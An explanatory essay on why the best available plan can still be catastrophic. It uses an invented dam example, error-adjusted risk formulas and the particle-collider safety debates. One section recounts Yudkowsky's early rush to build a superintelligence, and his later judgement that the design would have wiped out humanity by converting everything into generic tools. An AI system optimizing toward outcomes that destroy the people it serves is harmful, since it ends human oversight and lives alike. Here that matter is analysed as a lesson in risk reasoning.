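# When the Best Available Plan Can Still Be Catastrophic: Deciding Under an Unknown Risk of Fundamental Error

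## The argument and the terms it needs

A plan can rank above every alternative considered and still fail completely. Ranking plans against each other doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for the task. Risk analysts, decision theorists and safety engineers have each encountered this problem. It matters most where failure is permanent, since nobody can then learn from it and try again.

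Suppose someone has three old ropes and wants to hang a swing from a tree. They test the ropes, and the strongest holds up to 50 kilograms. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms sits on the swing and the rope snaps. The test correctly identified the strongest rope, but being the strongest of the three didn't mean it could hold 70 kilograms.

The argument concerns a *catastrophe*, which is a loss so large or irreversible that the decision-maker cannot try again. A broken swing that leaves someone with a bruise and a rope to replace is not a catastrophe in this sense.

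### The basic terms, worked through on a dam

In an invented example, a town council must choose between three designs, A, B and C, for a dam in the valley above the town, or decide not to build. For each design, engineers estimate how much the dam would be worth, in millions, if it stands, and how likely it is to collapse during its lifetime. A collapse would destroy the town, which the council counts as a loss of 20,000 million.

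The usual way to combine such figures is to calculate the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Design A is worth 500 if it stands, and the engineers put its chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000. Its expected value is 0.9999 × 500 − 0.0001 × 20,000, or about 498. B and C have lower expected values, so A is the *best available plan*, meaning the one that ranks first among the options the council compared.

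The engineers computed the figure of 1 in 10,000 from a *model*, a simplified description of the dam, the water and the rock, rather than by observing thousands of such dams. The model relies on a geological survey of the valley. The survey, model and calculation together make up the safety argument. The probability of catastrophe it yields is the *stated risk*, which holds only if the argument is sound. If the surveyors missed a layer of soluble rock under the valley floor, they made a *fundamental error*, which is a mistake in a plan's assumptions, model or calculation that makes its stated risk meaningless.

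Suppose there is 1 chance in 10 that the surveyors missed such a layer. This is the *chance of argument failure*. Suppose also that any of the three dams would have 1 chance in 2 of collapsing on such rock. This is the *risk if the argument fails*. The product of the two is 1 in 20, which is five hundred times the stated risk of design A.

| Option | Value if it stands | Stated risk | Expected value if the survey is right | Expected value with 1 chance in 10 that the survey is wrong |
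|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 498 | −527 |
| Design B | 450 | 1 in 10,000 | 448 | −574 |
| Design C | 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 400 | −620 |
| Not building | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Design A does better than B, and B better than C, in both columns. All three designs stand on the same rock, so an engineer could keep finding that A is best without learning whether the survey is right. Allowing for error doesn't necessarily rule out the plan. If the chance of a bad survey were only 1 in 100, design A would still come out at about 395.

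### Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the argument through his own plan to build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, as soon as possible. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. In *Sites*, a message announcing his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) gave readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

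By 1997 he had an argument that he thought held whatever the truth about morality might be. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays about his earlier mistakes, reconstructs it. Either life has meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome has a utility of zero (utility is a number for how good an outcome is), so this case gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and V the expected utility of a choice if it does. Building a mind able to discover that meaning then has an expected utility of p × V(build) + (1 − p) × 0, and waiting has p × V(wait) + (1 − p) × 0. The difference is p × [V(build) − V(wait)], which has the same sign for every p above zero. One may therefore act as if life certainly has meaning. Since humans still disagree about what that meaning is, he concluded that they should build the mind.

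The same reasoning was used to dismiss anyone who objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The objector either thought extinction was right or thought nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the superintelligence.

The algebra is correct, but the list of cases is incomplete. Yudkowsky later pointed out that the zero is inessential, because a utility of 100 for every outcome would also cancel. The argument requires that all outcomes be *equally* good, including everyone's death, unless some morality binds every possible mind. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (1999) raised a missing case, in which a goal has value only to the person who holds it. If that case has probability q, and people in it lose L if the machine kills them, the difference gains a term −q × L that does not cancel. The answer then depends on how large q and L are, and the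 1997 argument included no estimate of either.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a more conventional justification for the strategy. He described weighting the value of each possible future by its probability under each action, then taking the action with the highest total. One action might lead to "nanowar", a war fought with molecular-scale machines, with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with 50%; another might give 20% and 45%. He asked which futures were better or worse than others, rather than which were good or bad. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so he set a target of 2010 for the AI, preferably 2005, and thought humanity could not be picky about which Singularity it got. The haste makes some sense given that forecast. But he defined failure as an event that destroys intelligent life and so *prevents* the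 Singularity, which excludes the case where the Singularity is itself the disaster.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls a doubt he had in 2000. He thought some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life had no meaning. He had in mind Brian Atkins, who was then funding the institute. So he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine.

Yudkowsky (2001) set out a book-length design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, using "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them. It is the best evidence here because it is careful and he wrote it before he changed his mind. He tells designers to assume that the programmers will make fundamental philosophical errors, and that the first version must reach transhuman intelligence without an unrecoverable one. He wants to "oversolve" the problem, leaving a wide safety margin, and he designs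 the AI to recover from its makers' mistakes.

When he turns to policy, he goes back to comparing options, and the allowance for fundamental error that shaped the machine's design does not extend to the decision to build it. He warns against choosing a 95% chance of running a 90% existential risk (a risk of extinction or permanent ruin), with an alleged 5% chance of escaping all such risk, over a certain 20% risk. He is right that the first option is far worse, since its total risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9). But a plan with a one in five chance of ending humanity easily passes this test. In closing, he grants that nobody can eliminate the risk and asks only that no alternative strategy would do better.

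Yudkowsky's later account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* is consistent with this. He describes Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan he added for the supposedly unlikely event that life was meaningless. He otherwise kept his old strategy, because each small change of mind let him repair it. He still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

His thinking changed in 2002, when he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process while writing a science fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he defines this as a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Human intelligence and natural selection are both examples. The region need not be one that people would like. With this in mind, he reconsidered his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity, roughly by converting everything within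 reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

### The 2008 statement

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, drew the general lesson that a project could follow the rules of science, be run by decent people and be the best of all the candidates, and still kill everyone. He uses "Nature" there to mean physical fact, which good intentions do not change. "I was not being graded on a curve," he writes. A student graded on a curve can pass by beating the rest of the class. Yudkowsky had been comparing himself with his rivals, but the problem was equally hard with or without them.

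He then makes the more uncomfortable admission that the possibility of a fundamental mistake had "never been really real to me", even though he had claimed in his earlier arguments to take that risk into account and had given reasons for tolerating it. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also argues that people tend to allow too little for this risk because those who do not know the rules of a problem cannot work out how much harm their ignorance will do them.

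This is a memoir, and he admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the year, that he cannot stand to read his old writing, and that people who were present have already corrected him once. The documents of 1999 and 2001 support his account of the comparative reasoning, but they can't show what felt real to him. No one ever ran the 1997 design, for which he had no code ready, and he concluded that the plan would have been fatal by applying his later theory to his earlier proposal. The story illustrates a kind of error very clearly, but it isn't evidence of how common that error is among people who plan dangerous things.

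### Four claims that are easy to run together

The essay contains at least four claims, and they need different support.

The mildest claim is that a good decision can have a bad outcome. A careful driver with sound brakes can still be hit by a falling tree. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called billswift wrote that a person can take what really is the best possible course and still lose, and can only try to improve the odds. This is uncontroversial, and it is more a consolation than a warning because the decision was not at fault.

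Yudkowsky's remark about the curve makes the stronger claim that ranking is relative while success has a fixed requirement. A plan ranks first if no other plan in the set has a higher expected value, however low its own is. The council could add ten worse dams to its list, and design A would look more impressive without becoming any safer. Another commenter, timtyler, doubted that success is pass-or-fail. He argued that outcomes may come in a range, and that treating a problem as pass-or-fail could do serious harm if it is not. He has a point, because when outcomes vary by degree, a somewhat better plan gets a somewhat better result, and beating the alternatives is worth something. Yudkowsky's claim applies when there is a threshold, as there is for a rope or a dam, and whether a given problem has one is a question of fact.

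A planner can also state an allowance for error that has no effect on the calculation. The council's report might concede in its preface that every survey is fallible, but if the engineers go on using 1 in 10,000, the council could delete that sentence without changing any figure. The 1997 argument was a purer case, because its algebra guaranteed that the awkward possibility could never count. The 2001 design was a mixed case, because the allowance changed what Yudkowsky meant to build but not his intention to build it. An allowance can affect the calculation without reversing the decision. But there has to be some size of it at which the council would refuse to build, and the council has to ask whether the real figure might be that large.

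The argument depends on the fixed requirement and the idle allowance. Comparing the designs cannot reveal an error they all share, and the calculation omits the only number that could.

Yudkowsky concludes that only a rule could have saved him in his ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He compares going ahead to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, where a clever argument for taking the step has no effect on the mine. He also answers people who defend a project by saying they do not know it cannot work. If only a tiny share of possible designs would succeed, he argues, that defense is about as weak as not knowing that one's lottery ticket will lose.

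That is a good reason to demand evidence before acting, but not to demand certainty, and readers disputed the rule from the start. One of them, Alex_U, commented on Yudkowsky's essay to ask whether such reasoning would hold up every powerful technology, even the water wheel, until somebody proved it completely safe, which is virtually impossible. Waiting can also be dangerous, as Yudkowsky believed in 1999, and rivals may not wait. The council faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It can pay for more boreholes and lower the 1 in 10 chance to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but no amount of drilling will bring it to zero, and a rule that requires positive knowledge gives the council no way to decide when it has drilled enough.

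## Comparing the plan with stopping, waiting and options not yet found

The council will never be certain about the rock, so it has to decide with the knowledge it has. One could object that if design A really is the best available plan, the council should build it, because refusing would mean choosing something worse. The warning that the best plan can still be catastrophic would then be true, but it would never change what anyone did.

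Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was "nuts". If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine anyway, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would, so he wanted to make the first powerful machine as safe as possible.

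The objection is right if the figures are sound and "best" means the best of everything the council could do, including nothing. Turning down that option would then be a mistake, however frightening it is. But people can only rank the options they have thought of. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) separates the whole range of actions open to someone from the smaller set that the person "considers". The best option in the smaller set may be far worse than the best option in the whole range, and the ranking doesn't show how large the gap is.

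### The dam with new figures

Replacing the earlier figures with simpler ones helps show when the objection succeeds. Designs A, B and C are now worth 100, 90 and 60 million if they stand, and not building is worth 0. A collapse would destroy the town, a loss of 100,000 million, and the engineers put the chance of that at one in a million for each design. Design A has the highest expected value, at 0.999999 × 100 − 0.000001 × 100,000, or about 99.9 million, compared with about 89.9 million for B and 59.9 million for C.

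Suppose that A's true risk is 1 in 500 (how anyone could estimate this is a separate problem), and that the only firm able to build B and C has closed. A is now worth 0.998 × 100 − 0.002 × 100,000, or about −100. A is still the best dam available because it is the only one, but building nothing is better. If the council had asked its engineers only which dam to build, they could have correctly answered A, and the town would have been worse off for building it.

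Now suppose that without a dam the river will cause 150 million in flood damage over the next 50 years. Not building is then worth −150, so A is again the best option.

| Case | Design A | Not building | Better option | Chance that A destroys the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated risk is right | 99.9 | 0 | A | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The true risk is 1 in 500 | −100 | 0 | Not building | 1 in 500 |
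| The true risk is 1 in 500 and floods cost 150 | −100 | −150 | A | 1 in 500 |

In the last case, building A is consistent with the argument, but the council still cannot call A safe, because the floods made the alternative worse without changing the rock under the dam. A council that thinks A is safe may approve new houses below the dam, drop its evacuation plan and stop looking for a better option. If it sees A as the less bad of two dangerous options, it has a reason to keep looking until work starts and to tell residents about the risk.

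Vladimir Nesov, replying to Legg under the same essay, gave a more extreme version of the last case. He wrote that if doom is otherwise 99.9% probable, people should go ahead with a plan they know has a 1% chance of success. Such a plan would make survival ten times as likely but would still have a 99% chance of failing.

Nesov insisted that the 1% had to be known rather than hoped for, and he doubted that last-minute safety measures would get anyone that far. He compared them to working on a 150-bit key (a secret string of 150 ones and zeros) after finding the first 100 bits. Ten more bits are useless without the other 40. They improve the odds of a blind guess from about 1 in 10^15 to about 1 in 10^12, a thousandfold gain that makes no practical difference. This is a fair warning against taking comfort in a plan because it is much better than a rival. But he also called maximizing one's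 chances a ritual that doesn't matter unless it makes one win. This goes too far, because the only reason to carry out his own 1% plan is that 1% is more than 0.1%.

### What shortlists leave out

The council has listed some dams and the option of not building. It could also wait a year, drill more boreholes, build something smaller or look for another way to control the river.

These options can change the answer even when A beats not building. The 150 million of flood damage is the cost of never building. Spread evenly over 50 years, it comes to 3 million a year, and the dam's benefits add another 2 million a year, so waiting a year costs about 5 million, before counting the value of anything the council might learn. A lower dam might be worth only 40 million, after allowing for the floods it would not stop, but it would hold so little water that a collapse would wreck only a few riverside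 streets, at a cost of 2,000 million. At the same 1 in 500 risk, it is worth about 36 million, far better than either A or not building. A temporary earth bank that the council could remove later might do better still.

Yudkowsky's own shortlist had a gap of this kind, and the cause was partly social. He writes that he could not go back to working out what he did not know, because in his field "that mode doesn't exist". People got credit for having code or saying they were ready to write it, and anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that this mode did exist, as theoretical AI research, and that many academics worked in it. Yudkowsky replied that those academics no longer saw themselves as eventually building a general AI. They may both have been right, since people can fail to consider an option that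 is open to them.

Managers also leave out options. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied 356 decisions in American and Canadian organizations and found that managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of them. In one case, a company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer the right to sell a solar heat pump if the manufacturer developed a missing part, the heat wheel. The manufacturer searched for a suitable material for eight years without success. Its chief executive never tried a design without the wheel or asked what else might heat homes cheaply, and gave up only when falling energy prices made the project pointless.

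Nutt reports that the success rate rose from 56% to 70% when managers developed several options. But he counted a decision as a success if the organization put it to use and, on the long-term measure, kept using it for two years, so a dam that stood for three years and then collapsed would have counted as a success. The comparison also doesn't show that the extra options caused the difference, because managers who look for several options may be more careful in other ways.

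Experiments give a more direct measure of what people miss. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes studies in which students suggested ways to relieve a parking shortage at their university. A typical student produced about 11 ideas, of which two or three scored above 45 on a scale where the best idea scored 100. A fuller list of solutions had 25 ideas that scored above 45. Only 7% of the students thought of the top-rated idea, improving the local trolley and transit services, while 63% suggested a high-rise parking structure, which the student newspaper was covering heavily at the time.

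In a follow-up study, Gettys's group paid students up to a dollar for each good idea, but the payment made little difference. The students thought they had missed only about three good ideas. Gettys suggests that the same failure of memory explains both results, since people who cannot think of an option have nothing to remind them that it is missing.

The cutoff of 45 was arbitrary, as he acknowledges, and parking is very different from dam safety. A few people who were exceptionally good at producing varied ideas came close to the full list. But two related studies, in which people had to think of explanations for a set of facts, suggested that experts have much the same trouble as novices.

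In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*, Morris, Phillips, Huang and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments with 3,972 Americans. They found that people come up with a few actions that worked well in the past, even when that success has no bearing on the present problem, and then think carefully only about those few. Engineers who have spent their careers building dams will tend to think of dams, and their careful calculations will cover only the options they have already thought of. This is a particular handicap with catastrophes, because the actions that come to mind have usually never been tested in one.

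Gettys also found that pairs of students who worked together did no better than one student alone, whereas the combined ideas of two who had worked separately were clearly better. The council could therefore find more options with little effort by asking several people independently and merging their lists before anyone ranks them.

### Why the list is never complete

Even a longer list of options is incomplete, and John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that no agent acting in the real world can make a complete one. Pollock was an American philosopher who worked on how to make machines reason, and his main example is a robotic rover exploring an unknown planet.

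He shows that a plan is optimal only relative to a set of alternatives, and that nobody can fix that set in a satisfactory way. For example, a robot must take a document to one of two offices. Going to the first is worth 10 and going to the second is worth 8, so the first plan is optimal if these are the only alternatives. But going to the second office and then recharging the battery might be worth 13, and going to the first and then recharging might be worth 15. The comparison keeps changing as long as there are useful steps to add. Almost every plan has a better competitor, so if we adopted only optimal plans, we would adopt none.

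Pollock argues that the extra steps can be relevant, because the option missing from the list is sometimes a combination of others. Suppose someone with a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The listed choices are to take the gold, to take the silver, or to take both at once and risk breaking the springs. Taking both at once may rank first of the three, but making two trips is better, and that option appears on the list only if someone thinks of combining the first two.

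The remaining option is to compare plans that cover everything the agent will ever do, since nobody can add to those. But an agent that tracked 300 yes-or-no facts about the world would need instructions for 2^300 situations. That is about 10^90, more than the estimated 10^78 elementary particles in the universe that Pollock cites.

He concludes that agents have to act on the best plans they have found so far. If they have only one plan, they compare it with doing nothing. They adopt any change that improves on their current plans and drop it if they find something better.

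Simon had proposed a different rule, *satisficing*. The decision-maker sets a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might set a minimum of $15,000 and accept the first offer above that. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explains that he did not simply tell people to search until further searching costs more than it brings in, because they would have to estimate those costs and returns in a situation that was already too complicated for them.

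The two rules lead to different decisions in the case with the floods. Under Pollock's rule, the council should adopt A, which beats doing nothing by 50 million, and replace A if it finds something better. Under Simon's rule, if the council's standard is an expected value above zero, it should reject both A and not building, and keep searching. Each rule has a weakness when the loss would be permanent. Pollock's provisional decisions suit a rover, which can change its route when it learns that the sand ahead is loose, but the council cannot undo a collapse, so its decision is provisional only until the reservoir fills. Simon expected the standard to fall when good options are hard to find, which guarantees that people eventually find something acceptable. That does little harm to someone selling a house, but a tired council could lower its standard until it accepts a 1 in 500 risk.

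Simon informally gave students and friends a similar choice, in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. He offers this only as a casual observation, but the council should also look for such alternatives before it accepts A as the least bad choice.

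### Checking the case against doing nothing

Doing nothing should always be one of the options compared, but it isn't automatically the safe choice. When A's true risk was 1 in 500, building it was better than doing nothing only because the flood damage was put at 150 million. If the floods would really cost 80 million, doing nothing would be better, so the council should check the damage estimate as carefully as it checks the dam.

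If not building costs nothing, A is worth building only if its risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If not building leads to 150 million in flood damage, that limit rises to about 1 in 400. Anyone who wants the dam can therefore make a more dangerous design look acceptable by predicting worse floods.

A fair description of doing nothing covers the same 50 years as the plan and includes what residents might do in that time, such as raising their houses or moving uphill. It also includes any catastrophe that could happen without the plan. Suppose that 50 million of the 150 million is ordinary damage, and that the other 100 million comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that destroys the town. A still has the higher expected value, but building it doubles the chance of losing the town, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, which the single figure of 150 million doesn't show.

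Doubt about the models can count in favor of acting as well as against it. If the council doubts the geological survey, it should also ask how many years of river records the flood estimate rests on, because a short record can easily miss the worst floods. If the true chance of a town-destroying flood is 1 in 200, not building costs 550 million and A is better by a wide margin.

Yudkowsky's 1999 case for building AI quickly depended on the danger of waiting. The nanotechnological weapons he feared had not appeared by 2010, his target date for the AI. The danger may still have been real, but his forecast was at least as speculative as the AI it was supposed to justify.

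By 2008 he thought AI researchers weighed the two sides unequally. He wrote that they could picture a headline announcing that somebody else had got there first, but that killing everyone by their own mistake was not as real to them. One commenter on his essay accepted that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival can make sense, but said the argument goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Bias can also favor inaction. Voters may blame a council for drownings caused by a burst dam but forgive it for drownings in a flood it did nothing to prevent.

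## Estimating the chance that the reasoning behind the plan is wrong

Not building came out better than Design A only because we assumed that Design A's true risk was 1 in 500, rather than the 1 in a million the engineers had calculated. The council can't look up the true risk, but it can estimate how likely the engineers' argument is to be unsound and how dangerous the dam would be in that case.

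Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine these two estimates with the engineers' figure. They wrote when some people feared that a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A stated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and they point out that among a billion arguments that look watertight, many will have a hidden flaw.

### From the stated risk to the overall risk

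Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is unsound, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A). The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

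The vertical bar means "given". P(X | A) is the stated risk, P(not-A) is the chance that the argument fails, and P(X | not-A) is the risk if it does. P(A) is 1 − P(not-A).

Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 too. The overall risk is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the experts' figure.

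Among a billion such reports, each about a different danger, a million would be unsound. If 1 in 1,000 of the dangers they cover came about, there would be 1,000 catastrophes. The 999 million sound reports would account for about one more. So if one of these catastrophes happened, a mistake in the report would be a far likelier explanation than extreme bad luck.

More precise work on the same argument barely changes the overall risk. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, or even proved from their assumptions that the catastrophe was impossible, the overall risk would still be about one in a million. They also can't fix this by adding an allowance for error to their own report. They can allow for the failure of one step, for example by proving it in two ways, but Ord and colleagues note that judging whether the whole argument is sound takes a separate argument.

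The risk if the argument fails is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggests using the probability one would have assigned without the argument. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, the probability returns to about 50%. So an argument one trusts at 99% can lower a probability by a factor of about 100 at most, because the original probability still applies in the 1% of cases where the argument fails.

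The two estimates also have to use the same definition of "unsound". Most long technical reports contain some mistake, such as a misprint or a rounding error, but nearly all such mistakes leave the conclusion intact. If every mistake counts, the chance that the argument is unsound is high, but the risk of catastrophe if it is unsound is low. Counting only fundamental errors lowers the first estimate and raises the second. Combining the higher figure for each estimate would exaggerate the danger.

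The chance that the reasoning is wrong is worth estimating when the stated risk is small and the stakes are high, which rules out most everyday risks. A small allowance for error might raise a stated risk of 10% to 10.001%, too little to change anyone's mind, but the same allowance would double a stated risk of 0.001%. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, whereas the same extra chance of a house fire is too small to worry about.

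### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation because they find it easier to estimate the chance of failure for each part than for the argument as a whole. For the dam, the theory is the general science of how water moves through rock and how much load rock can bear. The model is the engineers' description of this valley, and the calculations use that description to produce a probability of collapse.

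The theory and the model only have to be *adequate*, which means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for a dam, although physicists know it fails for electrons. Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. Then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The model's probability is conditional on the theory, since a model derived from a bad theory will rarely be any good.

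Suppose the theory and the calculations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the model has an 8 in 1,000 chance. P(A) is then 0.999 × 0.992 × 0.999, or about 0.99, which leaves about a 1% chance that the argument is unsound. Eliminating every error in the calculations would only lower this to 0.9%. If more boreholes cut the model's chance of failure to 1 in 1,000, the total would fall to 0.3%, so the council should pay for drilling before it pays to have the calculations redone.

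Risk analysts often separate *parameter uncertainty*, doubt about the numbers that go into a model, from *model uncertainty*, doubt about which model to use. Engineers can deal with doubtful numbers by rerunning the model with, for example, weaker rock or higher water. But every run uses the same theory and code, so a mistake in either will affect all the results.

The formula treats calculation errors as independent of the other two kinds of error. That seems right for accidents such as a misplaced decimal point, but less so when a team wants a particular answer. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a result tend to build models that produce it. The same people may also stop checking their calculations once the answer looks right, in which case the errors would tend to occur together and push the estimate in the same direction.

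### Recalculating the three dams

In the dam example, designs A, B and C are worth 100, 90 and 60 million respectively if they stand, and each would bring a loss of 100,000 million if it collapsed. The engineers calculated a one in a million risk of collapse for each. But A is a novel design, B is a modest change to a familiar one, and C is a type that engineers have been building for a century. The council therefore puts the chance that the safety argument is unsound at 1 in 100 for A, 1 in 1,000 for B and 1 in 10,000 for C. It assumes that any of the dams would have a 1 in 5 chance of collapsing if its safety argument were unsound.

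Design A's overall risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.002. This is the same 1 in 500 risk as before, which gave A a value of about −100.

| Design | Expected value at the stated risk | Chance of argument failure | Overall risk | Expected value at the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | −100 |
| B | 89.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 70 |
| C | 59.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 58 |

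Design B is now the best available plan, and A, which had ranked first, is now worse than not building. In the earlier example, the bad survey put all three dams at equal risk, so A still ranked first. Here the ranking changes because the council trusts some of the arguments more than others.

A newer design could plausibly have a less reliable safety argument. Ben-Haim (2017), in *Does a better model yield a better argument?*, calls this an "innovation dilemma". He argues that the most innovative and sophisticated argument may not have the lowest probability of error, because a cruder standard method can involve less uncertainty. Even if design A's engineers might have the best software in the country, the council could have more reason to trust the old calculations for C. Ben-Haim adds that the probability of error is itself very hard to predict, so the factors of ten between the three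 designs serve only to simplify the arithmetic.

### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders that some critics thought might destroy the planet. At the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), in New York State, physicists smashed atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. One fear was that a collision would create a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

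Physicists usually answer such fears by pointing out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. But when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies off at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in a machine might leave a strangelet moving slowly enough to react with the matter around it. In 1999, the physicist Arnon Dar and his colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, which would end up inside newly forming stars. Dangerous strangelets would make those stars explode, so the team used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

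Ord and colleagues estimate that this argument has around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. This is more than a million times the stated risk, but it is the chance of a flaw, not of a disaster. The stated risk could still be about right if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below about 1 in 1.5 million, but showing that would take a separate argument.

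The argument had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, any observers would still be living on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

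A reader of *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* objected that we would still see other planets and stars disappearing. This is a good objection for strangelets, which would destroy one planet or star at a time. But it doesn't work for *vacuum decay*, another feared accident, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and reach observers before they could see it.

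This episode gives some support to both sides. Experts had relied on an unsound argument for five years, so the chance of argument failure was clearly not negligible. But the repaired argument gave a lower risk than the original, so the flaw had not led experts to underestimate the risk.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole. Ord and colleagues work out what someone would have to believe to find that risk acceptable, without estimating the risk itself. The overall risk is at least P(X | not-A) × P(not-A). About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so if the most anyone should accept is 1,000 expected deaths (a number chosen only for illustration), this product must be no more than 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the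 chance of disaster if it is unsound must be no more than 0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001, or 0.15%.

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning in CERN's safety report is wrong, the chance of disaster in that case must be below 0.015% for the risk to be acceptable. Counting future generations would lower this limit further. "Probing the Improbable" argues that it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without a real argument for it, so the report should not be the last word.

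The safety argument for the LHC kept changing, which bears on how likely it was to be wrong. Johnson (2017) describes the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a legal scholar's study of how courts should handle such cases. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. In 2003, a CERN group replied that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. A pioneer of that theory then questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis, finished in 2008, that relied on several lines of argument.

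As Johnson says, this doesn't mean that the LHC is dangerous. But in less than ten years, physicists had been wrong about one safety argument and CERN had stopped relying on another, so 1 in 10,000 looks like an optimistic estimate of the chance that any single argument about black holes is wrong. Johnson also points out that nobody had confirmed Hawking radiation by experiment, and that the LHC itself might do so. The safety case depended on the kind of theory the LHC was meant to test. All five members of the group that assessed the risk came from CERN's theory division, so they could easily have shared blind spots.

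### Whether allowing for error must raise the risk

An error in the argument could mean that the real risk is lower than the experts calculated. Rearranging the formula shows when this matters:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not-A) × [P(X | not-A) − P(X | A)]

Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound raises the risk estimate if the risk would then be higher than stated, and lowers the estimate if the risk would be lower. Ord and colleagues point out that when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. If experts had calculated a 99.9% chance of disaster, doubt about their argument would usually lower the estimate.

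One exception is Alexander's example of a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is called Bob. The draw might be rigged, but there's no reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favor, so his chance remains one in a billion. The two probabilities in the brackets are equal, so the correction is zero.

A reader of *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* made a better objection about the LHC. The theory that led physicists to think the machine might make black holes also predicts that they would evaporate. If the theory is nonsense, there would probably be no black holes. A disaster would happen only if the theory were right about black holes forming but badly wrong about them evaporating.

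This is a good reason to set P(X | not-A), the risk of disaster if the argument is wrong, much lower than one would for a dam, but it may not be enough. That risk is an average over all the ways the argument might be wrong. If 99% of them rule out a disaster and the other 1% give it a probability of 20%, the average is 0.2%, which is still above the 0.15% limit. Defending the LHC this way requires arguing that the dangerous errors are even rarer than in this example or leave a smaller chance of disaster.

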